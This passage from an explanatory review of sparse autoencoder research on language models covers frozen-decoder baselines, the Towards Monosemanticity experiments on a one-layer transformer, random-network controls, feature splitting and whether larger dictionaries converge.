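| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
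| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every fact unchanged. So the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than no edit. When the directions really are random, most of the ability to edit the model disappears. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test barely distinguished between any of the SAEs.

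The one-unit probing scores are too close to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the same kinds of test on another SAE from this layer with different random seeds. By that estimate, a difference between two single runs in one-unit probing is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035, and the gap here is 0.029. For interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 is small but probably real. For five-unit probing the threshold is 0.012, and the trained SAE leads the best baseline by 0.052, although Korznikov and colleagues report wider spreads for these scores than Chanin does.

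Interpretability and probing results depend only on when units activate, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder can therefore do well on both tests, and this wouldn't show that training learned nothing. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these tests, and it did worse, with only about 30 percent of its units scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. It is also the closest match to the 2023 SAEs, because their encoder and decoder weights were tied, so freezing the decoder weights would also freeze the encoder weights.

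The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline, but requiring each direction to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start leaves a lot of room to learn. A unit vector can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any unit vector at right angles to it, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Even requiring a cosine of 0.95 with the start would allow about 0.31.

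Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any unit being able to reach a given feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a cosine of 0.8 with the feature, but not a useful partial match. They also found that after a tenth of training, an ordinary SAE's directions typically still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting directions, though the SAE already explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end. They take this as a sign that SAEs do well without learning meaningful directions. It could equally mean that the soft-frozen SAE is close to an ordinary SAE stopped early, which would explain its good scores.

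The objection still applies to the 2023 interpretability scores, because a direction can score high without closely matching a feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for SAEs trained on networks with random weights. The objection is weaker against the editing result, since fixing the directions at random removed most of the effect on Gemma, but nobody in either study ran the Alice and Bob test with frozen weights.

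## Towards Monosemanticity: decomposing a one-layer transformer

In a deep network, a learned feature affects the output through all the layers above it, so Cunningham and colleagues could test their features only by editing activations and running the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues, who published a few weeks later, avoided most of this difficulty by using a one-layer transformer. Only a linear map and a normalisation step lie between its MLP neurons and its output. Each learned feature therefore raises or lowers the score (logit) of every possible next token roughly in proportion to the feature's activation.

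### The model and the autoencoder

The transformer had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, hoping the long training would give it cleaner representations. They trained a second transformer the same way from different random starting weights to compare the two.

They then collected MLP activation vectors from 40 million passages and trained SAEs on 8 billion of these vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 learned features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features.

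The encoder and decoder had separate weights, which helps when two dictionary directions are close together. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and ignore the biases. If the input is d₁, a tied encoder activates the first unit at 1 and the second at 0.8. An encoder with rows e₁ = (1, −4/3) and e₂ = (0, 5/3) gives 1 and 0 for d₁, and 0 and 1 for d₂. Each row has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction it detects. In the trained SAE, the encoder rows of related features also tilted away from one another, but less. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the main results on an open one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

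The team dealt with dead features using a procedure they called resampling. At four points in the first tenth of training, they looked for hidden units that had not activated on roughly the last 100 million vectors. For each dead unit, they picked an input with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on it, which favored badly reconstructed inputs. They then set the unit's dictionary direction and encoder weights to point in that input's direction. They scaled the new encoder weights to a fifth of the usual length so that the unit would activate only weakly at first and interfere little with the others.

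Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their analysis and thought the very rare features were an artifact of training the SAE. Nanda's replication casts some doubt on this. More than half of its features were very rare, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which appeared again with other random seeds. That suggests the direction reflects something in the model, but Nanda could not interpret it.

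Cunningham and colleagues had used tied weights and no resampling. Bricken and colleagues used far more data on a far smaller model and studied the MLP layer, where many of the other team's features had died.

### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied in detail four learned features that respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They chose these four because a simple program can recognise each kind of text, so they are not a representative sample of the learned features.

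Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text. For example, it often stays off on the prefix "al-", where a different learned feature activates. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with the program's estimate of whether the text was Arabic.

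The feature's effects on the output also fit the interpretation that it represents Arabic script. The tokens whose logits it raises most are Arabic characters and pieces of them. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model produce Arabic script. These effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

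No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, with weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 of them. In Nanda's replication, 92 percent of the features were spread over more than ten neurons.

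An SAE trained on the second transformer also learned an Arabic feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Their effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23, although both features clearly raised the logits of Arabic tokens. Most tokens in the vocabulary are unrelated to Arabic, and the features' small effects on them looked like noise that differed between the models.

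### The typical feature

To find out how common such features are, one author scored 412 activation intervals (narrow bands of activation strength) from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The team sampled the whole range of strengths because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. The score, out of 14, covered confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating tokens and the effects on the logits.

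The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but only one person did the scoring, so we can't know how far another would have agreed. The interpretations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some learned directions may be at a slight angle to the correct ones.

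Features also did better than neurons in automated tests with Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether it would raise the logit of a given token. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The team also measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution the SAE preserved:

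share recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP activations, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. The main run recovered 79 percent, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5 percent.

Bricken and colleagues thought these percentages overstated how well the SAE worked, mainly because of L₀. The model never learned to work without its MLP layer, so removing the layer raises the loss by an unusually large amount. In an invented example where L is 3.0, L₀ is 4.0 and L_SAE is 3.21, the SAE recovers 79 percent. If the baseline were instead the loss of a similar model trained without an MLP layer, say 3.4, the SAE would recover less than half. The team mentions unpublished experiments in which transformers trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

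The meaning of the 79 percent figure is also unclear. The last part of the loss probably depends on a long tail of rare features, so recovering 79 percent of the loss could mean recovering a much smaller share of the features. Some of the recovered loss also comes from learned features that nobody can interpret cleanly.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An SAE's features could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. To test this, the team shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled network's activations. The median automated activation score was higher for the shuffled network's features than for the trained network's.

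Many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to describe and predict and so raised their activation scores. Among features that were not tied to one token, the trained network's scored higher, while the shuffled network's scored about as badly as neurons. On the logit test, the shuffled network's features had a median of 50 percent, which is chance, against 74 percent for the trained network's. This is not surprising, since shuffled output weights could hardly do better, but it shows that the logit test can tell a trained network from an untrained one, which the activation score failed to do.

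*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first published in 2025, extends this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares TopK SAEs trained on the residual streams of the trained models with SAEs trained on versions whose weights were randomised in several ways. Features from the trained networks had higher automated interpretability scores in the smallest models, but the scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, which replaced each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

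(The paper describes the 2023 scores as having separated trained from random networks effectively. The appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* reports the opposite for the activation score.)

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse before any network processes it. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

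Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but z is just as sparse, so an SAE may be able to recover it from a network that has learned nothing. Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. Experiments on small networks gave some support to both ideas.

In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. The Arabic feature's effects on the output are much better evidence, but the team examined only a few features that closely.

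### Feature splitting and similarity across models

The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The three base64 features looked redundant at first. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, and both predicted much the same tokens, except that the digit feature gave less weight to further digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction nobody on the team had expected the model to make.

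"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return coarser versions of roughly the same set. If so, researchers have less need to know the correct number of features, and a small dictionary could summarize a large model.

The L1 penalty may also cause some of the splitting. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. As in the earlier example of two features that are active together, the penalty favours a single unit for "the" in physics text, even if the network represents "the" and physics separately. Bricken and colleagues thought that the network probably has some of these combined features. With separate features, it could only add the effects of "the" to those of physics, while a combined feature can raise the probability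 of exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics text.

The two transformers had similar features, which seemed to support the idea of true features. The team matched each feature from the first transformer with the feature from the second whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. The similarity is weaker evidence that they belong to the networks rather than the text, since both transformers learned from the same text and results from the shuffled network show that text alone can produce many features.

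These results changed how the team understood superposition. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features push each other apart and spread out fairly evenly. In the one-layer transformer, related features were clustered, and Bricken and colleagues think this is mainly because those features have similar effects on the output. The letter and digit features for base64 predict nearly the same tokens, so their directions are close. The team also raised the possibility that some features are continuous, multidimensional families. An SAE could then split such a family indefinitely, so there would be no correct number of features.

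### Do larger dictionaries converge?

Leask, Bussmann, Sharkey, Nanda and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture on GPT-2 and Gemma in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They took a hidden unit from a larger SAE and added it to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improved, the unit carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. A worse reconstruction meant that the unit duplicated information already in the smaller SAE.

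Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they used cosine similarity with the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary as a guide. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-unit dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". New units continued to improve the reconstruction at each doubling up to 12,288. At least for a model of this size, small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely rather than representing the same features more coarsely.

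Leask and colleagues also asked whether the units of a large SAE can be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, with 2,304 units, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. It broke a direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73 percent of the time.

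We would expect this if the sparsity penalty rewards combinations, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-2 has a feature for Einstein. If it does, that feature should have some of the same effects on the output as features for scientists and for Germany, so by Bricken and colleagues' clustering argument, its direction would overlap with the directions of those features anyway. The second SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45 percent could include something specific to Einstein.

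A different test holds the network fixed and changes only the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the units of two such SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 units shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 units shared 30 percent. Even across nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the Pythia units appeared in only one SAE, and many of those units were interpretable.

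Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew. If larger dictionaries were approaching one true set of features, agreement should eventually rise. Insufficient training could explain part of the decline, because longer training increased agreement and larger SAEs may need to train for longer. Two SAEs could also disagree because they found different parts of a true set that is much larger than either dictionary.

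The result applies less directly to the 2023 SAEs because Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, and they found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more with each other. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported over 90 percent agreement. The features of a small L1 dictionary may well be reproducible, then, but the network does not necessarily use them, and none of these studies found evidence that larger dictionaries converge on a single set of features.

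### Larger models and practical tasks

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead. Practical tests were less encouraging. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by methods absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new disguises. A classifier using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. The team made SAE research a lower priority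 but kept SAEs as a tool for tasks such as finding flaws in datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could find similar flaws. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition might not beat an ordinary probe at classification, so the harmful-request test is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the right features. His objection to that experiment is fair, but the DeepMind team had also based its decision on failures at other tasks and on known defects of SAEs. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features are useful for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour in particular settings, even though an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several.
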